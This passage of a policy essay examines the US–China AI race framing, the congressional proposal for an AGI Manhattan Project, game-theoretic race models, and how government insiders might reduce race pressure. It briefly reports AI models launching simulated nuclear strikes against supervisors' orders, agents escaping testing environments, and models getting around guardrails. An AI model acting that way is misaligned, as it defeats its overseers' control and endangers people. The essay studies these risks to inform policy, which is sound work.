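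Nine witnesses then testified. The USCC's published agenda lists two from CSET, two from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank. The panel on military uses was titled "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum," so the commission was already using the word "race" before the RAND researchers testified. In the text CSET posted, one of its witnesses described the testimony as a review of Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind commercial AI development and the country's AI governance.

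Staff from institutions that had received Open Philanthropy money helped inform a commission that later called for a race. The record does not connect any of them to the recommendation or show what motivated them. A quantum physicist at RAND, for example, may have no view on AI catastrophe. Private conversations could have mattered more than the hearings, but the briefing topics that the commission chose to name, such as Hong Kong and Chinese overhead surveillance, do not include AI. As far as anyone can document, the proposal came from a commissioner who wanted to beat China and whose colleagues were already inclined to agree.

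Some effective altruists nevertheless blamed themselves. One person wrote on the movement's forum, "And we contributed to this," and said they had spent the day crying. They pointed mainly to *Situational Awareness*, the essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that put the "free world" first and reached many important readers. The same person doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written it without the community's ideas and the mentors he found there. Another participant thought Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essay might turn out to have mattered more than the commission.

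Others rejected the charge. One pointed out that opinion in the movement ran against great-power conflict, and that the essayist's mentors had surely not hoped for an arms race. The same person added that physicists of the 1930s trained the people who built the bomb, but that it would be odd to hold the whole profession responsible. A third argument concerned the many AI policy people who supported export controls on chips, which one commenter regarded as a declaration of hostility toward China.

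We can learn something from the remorse about how the community saw itself, but very little about the commission. Nobody in the discussion showed a connection between the essay and any commissioner. The content is consistent with the essay having influenced the proposal, and so is the timing, since the essay appeared in June 2024 and the commission finished its report in October. But Aschenbrenner held no government post, so if his essay did influence the proposal, someone outside government did what the doubters fear insiders will do.

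By the spring of 2025, Gladstone AI was investigating how an American superintelligence project might work. The company had warned of extinction-level risks in an earlier study for the State Department, but it did not reject the project out of hand. It concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, which gave the project's supporters another reason to involve the security agencies.

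### Objections to a crash program

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, responded to the commission that "an AGI race is a suicide race." He argued that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. He called the proposed project a growing threat to US national security, which kept the nation as the thing to protect but made the project the danger instead of China. That is a clever way to address Congress, but it also accepts national security as the right standard for judging the project, which would have worried Huysmans.

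A milder group of critics shared the proposal's goal but objected to its model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) considered American leadership in AGI vital to the economy and national security, but they thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a comparison and preferred the Apollo program, as an effort of the whole society. Lovely also relayed an observation that the commission had compared its program to the bomb rather than the moon landing. The choice of name affects how Beijing reads the program, because Apollo was also a race, but losing it did not threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

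The most developed reply was *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. They argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. In outline:

1. Superintelligence would give the state that controlled it a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. Governments are rational and understand this.
3. A government that saw its rival getting close would therefore have a reason to attack or sabotage it.
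4. A race would make it more likely that the winner lost control of its own system.
5. A system powerful enough to overcome any foreign state would also threaten liberal democracy at home.
6. Both governments are therefore better off if neither races, and each will hold back if it can trust the other to do the same.

Kuiken plainly believes something like the claim about decisive advantage, since he speaks of a perpetual disadvantage. In its written findings, the commission says more cautiously that a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power." That could mean an edge that rivals wear down over time, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. If the advantage from AGI would be large but not decisive, a government might want to race for it without frightening anyone into war. Katzke and Futerman answer Kuiken well, but their answer is less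 complete for someone who expects AGI to do about as much for the economy and the armed forces as a very good decade would.

The assumption that governments understand all this is weaker, because many officials in both capitals may not believe in superintelligence. If they don't, an American program would alarm Beijing less than the argument predicts, at least at first. But a public crash program with a wartime name would be an effective way to persuade Beijing that superintelligence is a real prospect.

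If a government thought it was losing the AI race, covert sabotage of data centers, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts, seems more plausible than open war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a weapon. But American officials considered striking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and held back, and nobody attacked the Soviet program. Countries with nuclear weapons have been very reluctant to attack one another directly.

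The commissioners had little to say about the risk of losing control of AGI. When Axios asked about it, Kuiken said he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way." His answer is about who should own AGI and doesn't address the worry that nobody would be able to control it. How much weight that danger deserves depends on how difficult control turns out to be and on how close the race is, since a country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind.

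The worry about democracy applies fairly directly to the commission's text, which would give the executive branch broad new powers without adding oversight. But a private company that built superintelligence would pose the same problem, and voters have even less control over a company.

None of this is enough to show that each side will hold back if it trusts the other, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the American government values sole control of superintelligence at 100, mutual restraint at 80, and both Chinese control and loss of control at 0. If both countries race, it expects a 60% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 70% chance of keeping control of the system. A race is then worth 42 on average, far less than the 80 for mutual restraint.

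If China holds back, the United States is almost sure to build AGI first, and it can work slowly enough to keep control nine times in ten. Racing alone is then worth about 90, compared with 80 for restraint. Trust makes things worse here, because a government confident of Chinese restraint has more reason to cheat. For Katzke and Futerman to be right, something has to reduce the value of racing alone to below 80. The 90 already accounts for the risk of losing control, which is smallest in this case. A Chinese attack would reduce the value enough if the chance of one were above one in nine and it destroyed everything the United States hoped to gain. Harm to democracy at home could also reduce it enough.

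So much depends on whether a country racing alone has to fear being stopped. The argument still shows that two countries racing each other may both end up with much less than they could have had, and Kuiken has not replied to that in his public remarks. At an event in May 2025, he dismissed the people in Washington who worry about setting off an arms race, saying one was already under way.

### What happened next

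In early 2025 Kuiken and a fellow commissioner, Randall Schriver, were still promoting the idea and circulating the report to lawmakers and officials, but Congress was busy with the budget. In May Kuiken put the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta each planned to invest more than that in 2025 alone, much of it in data centers. Public funding on the scale of Kuiken's estimate would have done more to give the government a say in the race than to speed it up, although a DX rating might have done both.

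Helberg had told Reuters that electricity was holding back the training of large models, and had mentioned a more modest measure, faster permits for data centers. This measure was not part of the recommendation and could be justified without mentioning AGI. Trump signed an order to speed up the permits in July 2025.

The USCC's attention had shifted by its next annual list, the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). Its proposals on AI chips aimed to keep them from China, through tracking technology in exported chips and a rule that foreigners could only rent the most powerful ones through the cloud. The national goal with a deadline was now "Quantum First" by 2030. To support it, the commission wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" toward quantum computers able to break codes, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced efforts. Kuiken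 had made the same argument about AGI, but without openly calling it a presumption.

The commission may not have given up on AGI. One of its 2025 recommendations, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex. Schriver and Kuiken, who did most to defend the 2024 proposal, had become chair and vice chair by the time the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18, 2026. That report's chapter on AI is about China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI production "from Wafer to Weights," which is a contest over supply chains and market share with no single finish line. In separate work on China's open-source models, the USCC has described the two countries as following "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won," with China betting on open models and wide adoption. This is hard to reconcile with Helberg's picture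 of two countries running the same race.

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of linking the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, some of which began as Manhattan Project sites, and of using AI on them to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. It described the country as being in a race for technological dominance in AI. But the Genesis Mission is meant to do science with AI, not to acquire AGI, and an executive order cannot appropriate money.

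The "Super Intelligence Force" followed in October 2026. It is a task force on AI in general, though its name suggests the program that the commission wanted. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that Trump had been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence." An order of September 29 had directed federal agencies to use the new term.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and the former AI czar David Sacks are also members, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.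 It has no statutory authority or budget, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

The task force's mandate mixes the two framings. Trump wrote that it would coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence," which is a mild form of race framing, since it assumes America is already ahead. The force is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, and to produce a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibilities. It had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Early on, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with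 a 120-day clock*). The report is due in the first half of February 2027, with the exact date depending on when the 120 days began.

Putting an intelligence chief in charge treats AI as a security matter, and Bigo would expect the agencies involved to start seeing it through their usual categories. But governments demand incident reports in response to risks, and Ferguson's agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. A Manhattan Project would have made the same companies its main contractors.

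Two years after the proposal, the president talks of leading the world in super intelligence, and comparisons with the Manhattan Project have become respectable in the White House. But there is no public sign that Congress has funded a program to acquire AGI or granted the broad multiyear contracting authority, or that the Pentagon has given the AI industry a DX rating. Judged by the measures granted, this securitizing move has so far failed, though a classified program would not appear in the public record.

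## Whether China is racing, and whether American talk makes it race

Jacob Helberg offered no evidence in 2024 for his claim that China was racing toward AGI. Researchers and congressional committees have since gathered a good deal. If Beijing is racing to AGI whatever Washington does, a safety-minded adviser who reports this gives their agency information it needs, but if Beijing isn't, the same report may help to start a race.

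"China is racing" can simply mean that China competes in AI, as it does in electric cars. It can also mean that China is trying to build AGI before anyone else, or that its leaders treat AGI as a matter of national survival. American officials often support these stronger claims with facts that show only that China competes.

### China as a competitor

China is certainly competing. In October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Such percentages depend heavily on the test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) had already reported that the gap fell from 9 percent to 2, so 3 percent cannot be a record low on the same scale.

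Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's top models were several months or more behind American ones (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). The gap in resources is much wider. By Chan's figures, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

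In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a much more alarmed account. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. The committees consider this a deliberate strategy in which state money and subsidized computing let Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while customers come to depend on the models, and the developers then tighten the terms.

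The committees also wrote that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that five months earlier had seemed too dangerous to release. That is still a lag of about five months, but the bigger change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

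The House committees describe a contest for customers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that David Sacks, as White House AI czar, similarly defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." On this evidence, both governments are competing for market share, which either could win without AGI.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that there is an arms race in military AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he pointed out that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the American defense budget. He sees an "adoption competition," in which working out how to use the technology matters more than getting it first, as was true of tanks and aircraft. But he worries about an arms race in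 speed. A military whose weapons react faster than people can think puts pressure on its rivals to take people out of the decision too, and that could happen without anyone seeking AGI.

### Whether China wants AGI first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the best-known case that China is not racing the United States to superintelligence and the permanent dominance that would follow. He does not deny that the two countries compete in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in 2025 and published in 2026. But a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found that the story of this one was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

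Ó hÉigeartaigh also sees a danger in the gap between officials who believe in superintelligence and those who don't. Some will push for it, while others think it is a fantasy but support many of the same measures to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him asking whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

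Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that China's top leaders have not made it a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found a race to AGI only among American companies.

Chinese government documents mostly support them. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through industry and public services and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," but Transformer points out that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose" AI and less loaded than the English one. Beijing has also made no concerted effort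 to centralize computing power, as a state project to build AGI by the American method would require.

Chan told the House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describe developers who compete on other things, such as making models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into robots and vehicles. Both attribute this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry. The constraints complicate the argument, since a country that pursues efficiency because it lacks chips might pursue something else once it had them.

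The main evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026, lab leaders were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training." jacquesthibs's impression was that these companies had come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

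People often apply a double standard when they say America is racing to build AGI and China is not, because they judge America by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but China by its government. Both countries have companies that seek AGI, though the Chinese ones have far less money, and neither government is known to fund an AGI program. The American government talks about winning far more than the Chinese government does. China could have a secret project, but it would need enough chips and electricity to give intelligence agencies something to look for.

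The Transformer article, which criticizes race framing, is based on research by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The main funder of the article's publisher is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also launched CSET. The same donor therefore helps pay for criticism of the thinking that CSET's alumni took into government.

### Whether China treats AGI as a matter of survival

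In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article presented AI itself as a threat to all of humanity, a move toward what securitization theory calls humanity macrosecuritization. It did not support the idea that China must get AGI before America does, but it did not call for slowing down either, and it may have reflected only the journal's own view.

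Chinese leaders come much closer to treating chips as an emergency. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, which is almost the theory's own phrase. Chan calls China's effort to make its own chips a "Manhattan Project-like program."

China lets its companies give away their best models, which a government would probably not do if it thought its survival depended on reaching AGI first. Rendall and colleagues also haven't found anything like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. But some signs point toward more control. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and Chinese AI leaders have reportedly been warned not to travel to the United States, partly for fear that someone would press them for secrets. Ordinary commercial rivalry could also explain these steps.

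### From American talk to a Chinese race

A *self-fulfilling race* is one that begins because each side believes the other is already racing. Contributors to a Cambridge essay collection, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, think that the power of race framing lies less in its accuracy than in its ability to come true in this way. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. For that to happen, roughly the following has to occur:

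1. Influential Americans say that China is racing to AGI.
2. Washington acts on this belief.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants AGI in order to dominate them.
4. They begin a race for AGI of their own.
5. Americans take the Chinese effort as proof that they were right.

There is plenty of evidence that Americans talk about an AI race with China. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company could not keep up without billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In July 2025, the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

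Washington has also acted, imposing chip export controls in October 2022. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces the controls to a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI, which turned into a concern about China reaching AGI first. Safety-minded officials are most likely to have had an influence at this stage.

There is much less evidence about how Chinese leaders interpret what Americans say. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the reaction the theory predicts, but the comment comes from one unnamed person. Chinese officials reacted far more visibly to the export controls,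 which Chan says sent "shockwaves" through the party and the state.

The controls changed Beijing's chip policy. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for decades, but Chan credits two rounds of American restrictions with turning this into an accelerated national effort. Nothing comparable has happened with AGI. China left AGI out of the AI+ plan it issued in August 2025, nine months after the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project and a month after the White House published *Winning the Race*. If American talk were enough to start a Chinese race, that plan would have been a natural place for it to show.

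DeepSeek's R1 model shows how an American restriction on chips can encourage a Chinese advance that American officials then use to argue for going faster, even if China has no AGI program. Chan says the shortage of chips pushed Chinese laboratories to get more out of less computing power. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its training efficiency surprised Americans. Sacks, the AI czar, cited R1 as proof that the race was close and that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's safety order.

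The evidence that China reacts to American moves is good for chips but mostly speculative for AGI. It also suggests that Beijing responds more to American actions than to American statements. An insider's classified memo about Chinese ambitions will not alarm anyone in Beijing by itself, but an export rule based on it might. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that each round of controls gives China a reason to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

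If Beijing starts an AGI program in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether American talk caused it or whether AI had become so capable that any government would want such a program. Growing Chinese belief in powerful AI does not have to lead to a race. The *Qiushi* article appeared in the same week that Trump and Xi agreed on what Trump called "joint guardrails" for AI.

### An argument against regulation

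Talk of a race with China already affects American politics, whatever it does to Beijing. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that OpenAI has used the same argument against copyright rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China.

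Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds that officials and companies in both countries use the race this way, and calls the outcome "mutually assured deregulation." Each government drops safeguards for fear that the other will, and both end up exposed to the same accidents and misuse. The American half of this account is well documented. For China, Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push them toward AI and other core technologies. That is clearer evidence of industrial ambition than of deregulation. The remark in Shanghai fits Abiri's account better, because it describes how American talk of a race weakens the people who want safeguards in China.

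China is still regulating AI, however. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list a proposed national system for overseeing AI safety, a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and an international governance plan announced in July 2025. They complain that American policymakers hear there is little discussion of risk in China. An insider who corrected that impression would remove one of the main arguments against American safety rules, without having to say which country is ahead.

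### A model of racing and safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams with fixed capabilities try to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.3 brings a 70 percent chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

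A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its *enmity* toward that rival. If its enmity is 1, it considers the rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each one's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety of 0.5. A team that raised its safety to 0.51 would gain 0.005 on average, because its victory would be 0.01 safer and it wins half the time. It would also lose about 0.005, because its chance of winning would fall by about one percentage point and a victory is worth 0.5. Neither team therefore gains by changing its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

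Now suppose both teams learn that A's capability is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. B will lose if it is careful, and it thinks losing is as bad as disaster, so it drops all precautions and scores 0.5. To stay ahead, A has to cut its safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, A could stay ahead with a safety of 0.7, and the chance would be 30 percent. In general, when both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

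The three concluded that information about capabilities can increase the danger. Working out the average chance of disaster for two teams shows where the increase comes from:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both | 67% | 42% |

Most of the harm comes from a team learning its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. Also learning the rival's capability does not increase the average danger in the first column and reduces it in the second. A strong team that doesn't know its rival's capability has to guard against a close race, but it can be more careful once it learns that the rival is far behind. Knowing the rival's capability increases the danger when the race turns out to be close.

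Lower enmity raises safety in every row of the table, so in this model, persuading officials that a safe Chinese AGI would be better than a disaster makes everyone safer. More teams lower it. With four teams that know nothing and an enmity of 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues combines the security dilemma with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of going first. They also found closely matched rivals especially dangerous, according to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). But they found that investing in safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* more safety always makes the winner's AI less dangerous. If Stafford and colleagues are right, an agency that gets better safety techniques from a safety-minded insider may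 use them to move faster rather than to reduce risk.

### Estimating Chinese progress

Analysts who estimate Chinese progress for an intelligence agency can't avoid influencing how cautious it is. The agency has a reason to cut corners if it hears that China is close, and room for caution if it hears that China is far behind. This does not justify shading the estimate, because an analyst who understated Chinese progress to keep everyone calm would lose credibility after the next surprise, and there probably will be one. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, the two governments and their companies have little incentive to disclose progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition is rarely clear until an event such as the release of R1 reveals it.

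American laboratories already know a great deal about their own capabilities, so the last two rows of the table are the relevant comparison for the analyst. In those rows, a better estimate of the rival does no harm on average and may do some good. However, the model assumes that both sides learn the same things, while a classified estimate informs only one side.

A leading American laboratory feels the most pressure from its nearest rival, which is often another American laboratory. If two American companies are a month apart and China is five months behind, the leader hurries because of the other American company. An official may still cite China as the reason for hurrying, and an analyst can point out that the pressure comes from domestic competition.

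The model assumes that every team wants to win, so it leaves out differences in intentions. Readers told only that Chinese models are 3 percent behind may assume that China is pursuing the same goal. Chan told the House committee that China lagged by several months and that its government was pursuing something other than AGI. He could be wrong about the government's goal, or the goal could change, so intentions need regular checking just as benchmark scores do. Signs to watch for would include a concentration of chips under state control, an end to the release of open models, and new secrecy around the leading laboratories.

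## How people inside agencies could calm the race

Analysts might slow the race by assessing China's progress accurately. Other insiders might do so by persuading an agency that the AI system itself is the danger, steering money toward testing and security instead of a crash program, or keeping American officials talking to Beijing. These jobs are in different parts of the government, and some are much better documented in public than others.

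### Correcting the estimate of China

Estimates of Chinese AI come from analysts with security clearances and the officials who tell them what to look for. Correcting an estimate changes a decision only if leaders were already close to deciding the other way.

No public document shows a safety-minded insider talking an American agency out of an exaggerated view of Chinese AI. The closest example is a set of test results that the Commerce Department's AI institute published in September 2025. Its staff found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security. Officials could have taken this as a reason to relax, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

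RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative works on what leaders believe about the technology. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who has long funded work on AI catastrophe. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers written for the initiative and the University of Pennsylvania. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from AGI, regardless of what it can do. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons may attack first, even if the rival never could.

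An adviser could point out in a briefing that James Fearon doubts AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off outside networks, while the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation. If he is right, coming second in AI would be a serious loss but the country would survive, so there is less reason to take risks to avoid it.

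But Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the long, murky period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous time, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues the opposite, that competition already makes companies cut corners and the consequences get worse as the systems improve. An official who wanted to go faster could still cite RAND. The volume doesn't show which of its arguments policymakers believed.

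Analysts also have to answer the question they are given. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize foreign AI technologies, uses and policies "that pose a threat" to American security and competitiveness. An analyst who finds a new Chinese cyberweapon has followed that instruction, but one who notices that China's national AI plan leaves out AGI may have no obvious place to report it, even though that finding is at least as important.

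### Treating the AI system as the danger

An agency that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to be careful no matter what China does. Creating that fear requires someone who helps write policy or a technical expert who can show officials a system misbehaving.

The clearest trace of the idea in American security policy is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on October 24, 2024. Biden wrote that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections. He also ordered tests of whether new models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the building of other models that could. This is close to the worry about loss of control that brought AI safety people into government.

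In the same memorandum, Biden often framed AI as a race. He warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors," who might soon spend more on AI research than American developers could without government help. He never named China. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that early strategy papers on nuclear and space technology had inspired the memorandum. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* gives the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a huge American arms buildup, although Biden recommended nothing like that.

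Ben Buchanan, who had come from CSET, was the White House's special adviser on AI at the time. He may have written the passages about autonomous behavior, but no public draft shows who did.

Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, make a public case for arms control in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They cite experiments in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. When Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

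These models are now old, and a text-based game is very different from a real command system. Still, a general can understand the result without an opinion about superintelligence. Fujimoto and Benz wrote in their own names, not the laboratory's, and have not said whether they work there because they fear an AI catastrophe.

Incidents may persuade officials more than insiders do. The Trump administration became more cautious in June 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes this partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their guardrails. Another cause was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that it could help attackers break into sensitive systems. People inside the government had been warning about such risks for years, and they may have contributed by having tests and procedures ready when their superiors wanted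 them.

### Testing and security instead of a crash program

A president who hears that AI is dangerous will want to do something about it, and testing models and securing them against theft are options besides racing. If government testers find before release that a model can help build a weapon, its developer can fix the model. If nobody can steal the model, an American company has less reason to fear that a rival will catch up overnight. Both measures are positive linkage, since they protect other countries too.

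This work needs technical staff more than it needs senior officials. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano had helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback and had warned publicly for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. His job was to design tests for capabilities that bear on national security. The institute was a civilian body, but Christiano is otherwise one of the clearest publicly known examples of a safety-minded insider.

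A senior official told CSIS that Biden's memorandum was "a formal charter" for the institute. Biden gave the institute's staff 180 days to test at least two leading models before release, if the companies agreed. They were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could act autonomously in dangerous ways. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to run classified tests on cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy was to cover nuclear weapons. The testers were to report to the president at least once a year.

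Biden addressed the security dilemma directly in one instruction, which told the agencies planning classified biological tests to make sure nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. Nothing connects this instruction to Matheny, who had IARPA's reviewers ask a similar question years before, but the concern had reached a presidential document.

On November 19, 2024, the congressional commission on China proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI. The next day, the institute announced TRAINS, a group in which it would test models with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. An official looking for a response to powerful AI that week could choose between a crash program and a testing program that already had staff.

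Biden also extended American counterintelligence to AI companies. The memorandum covers "critical technical artifacts," meaning anything that would make it much cheaper to copy a powerful system, such as a model's weights. That May, RAND researchers had published a guide to protecting weights. They described five levels of security, the highest meant to stop the best-equipped foreign governments.

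The testing program had two large gaps. Companies could refuse to take part, and the institute had no say over AI that the security agencies wanted for their own use, which Biden left to the agencies buying it. The institute's experts could therefore examine a chatbot before its public release, but not the military systems most likely to alarm Beijing. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) called the memorandum progress but asked for compulsory requirements.

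Officials also defended safety as a way to go faster. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that security and trustworthiness would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down," because agencies hesitate to adopt systems they don't trust. That is a sensible way to persuade a general to support testing, but it is also the effect that Stafford and colleagues found in their model, where better safety techniques encouraged developers to deploy sooner.

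The Biden administration had no crash program, but it certainly meant to stay ahead. Sullivan wanted to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of electricity for AI, in a country whose total capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts. *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard* (Brainard, 2024), issued on the day of the signing, called keeping the lead in the most advanced models vital to national security.

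### Talking to Beijing

Diplomats and the staff of the National Security Council are in the best position to keep contact with China going. Talks can help because each side learns what the other fears, and because any limit they agree on removes something they might otherwise race to build.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Chhabra had been a fellow at CSET, so someone from the network around Open Philanthropy had a documented role in talks with China. It is not on record whether he went into government because he was concerned about catastrophic risk.

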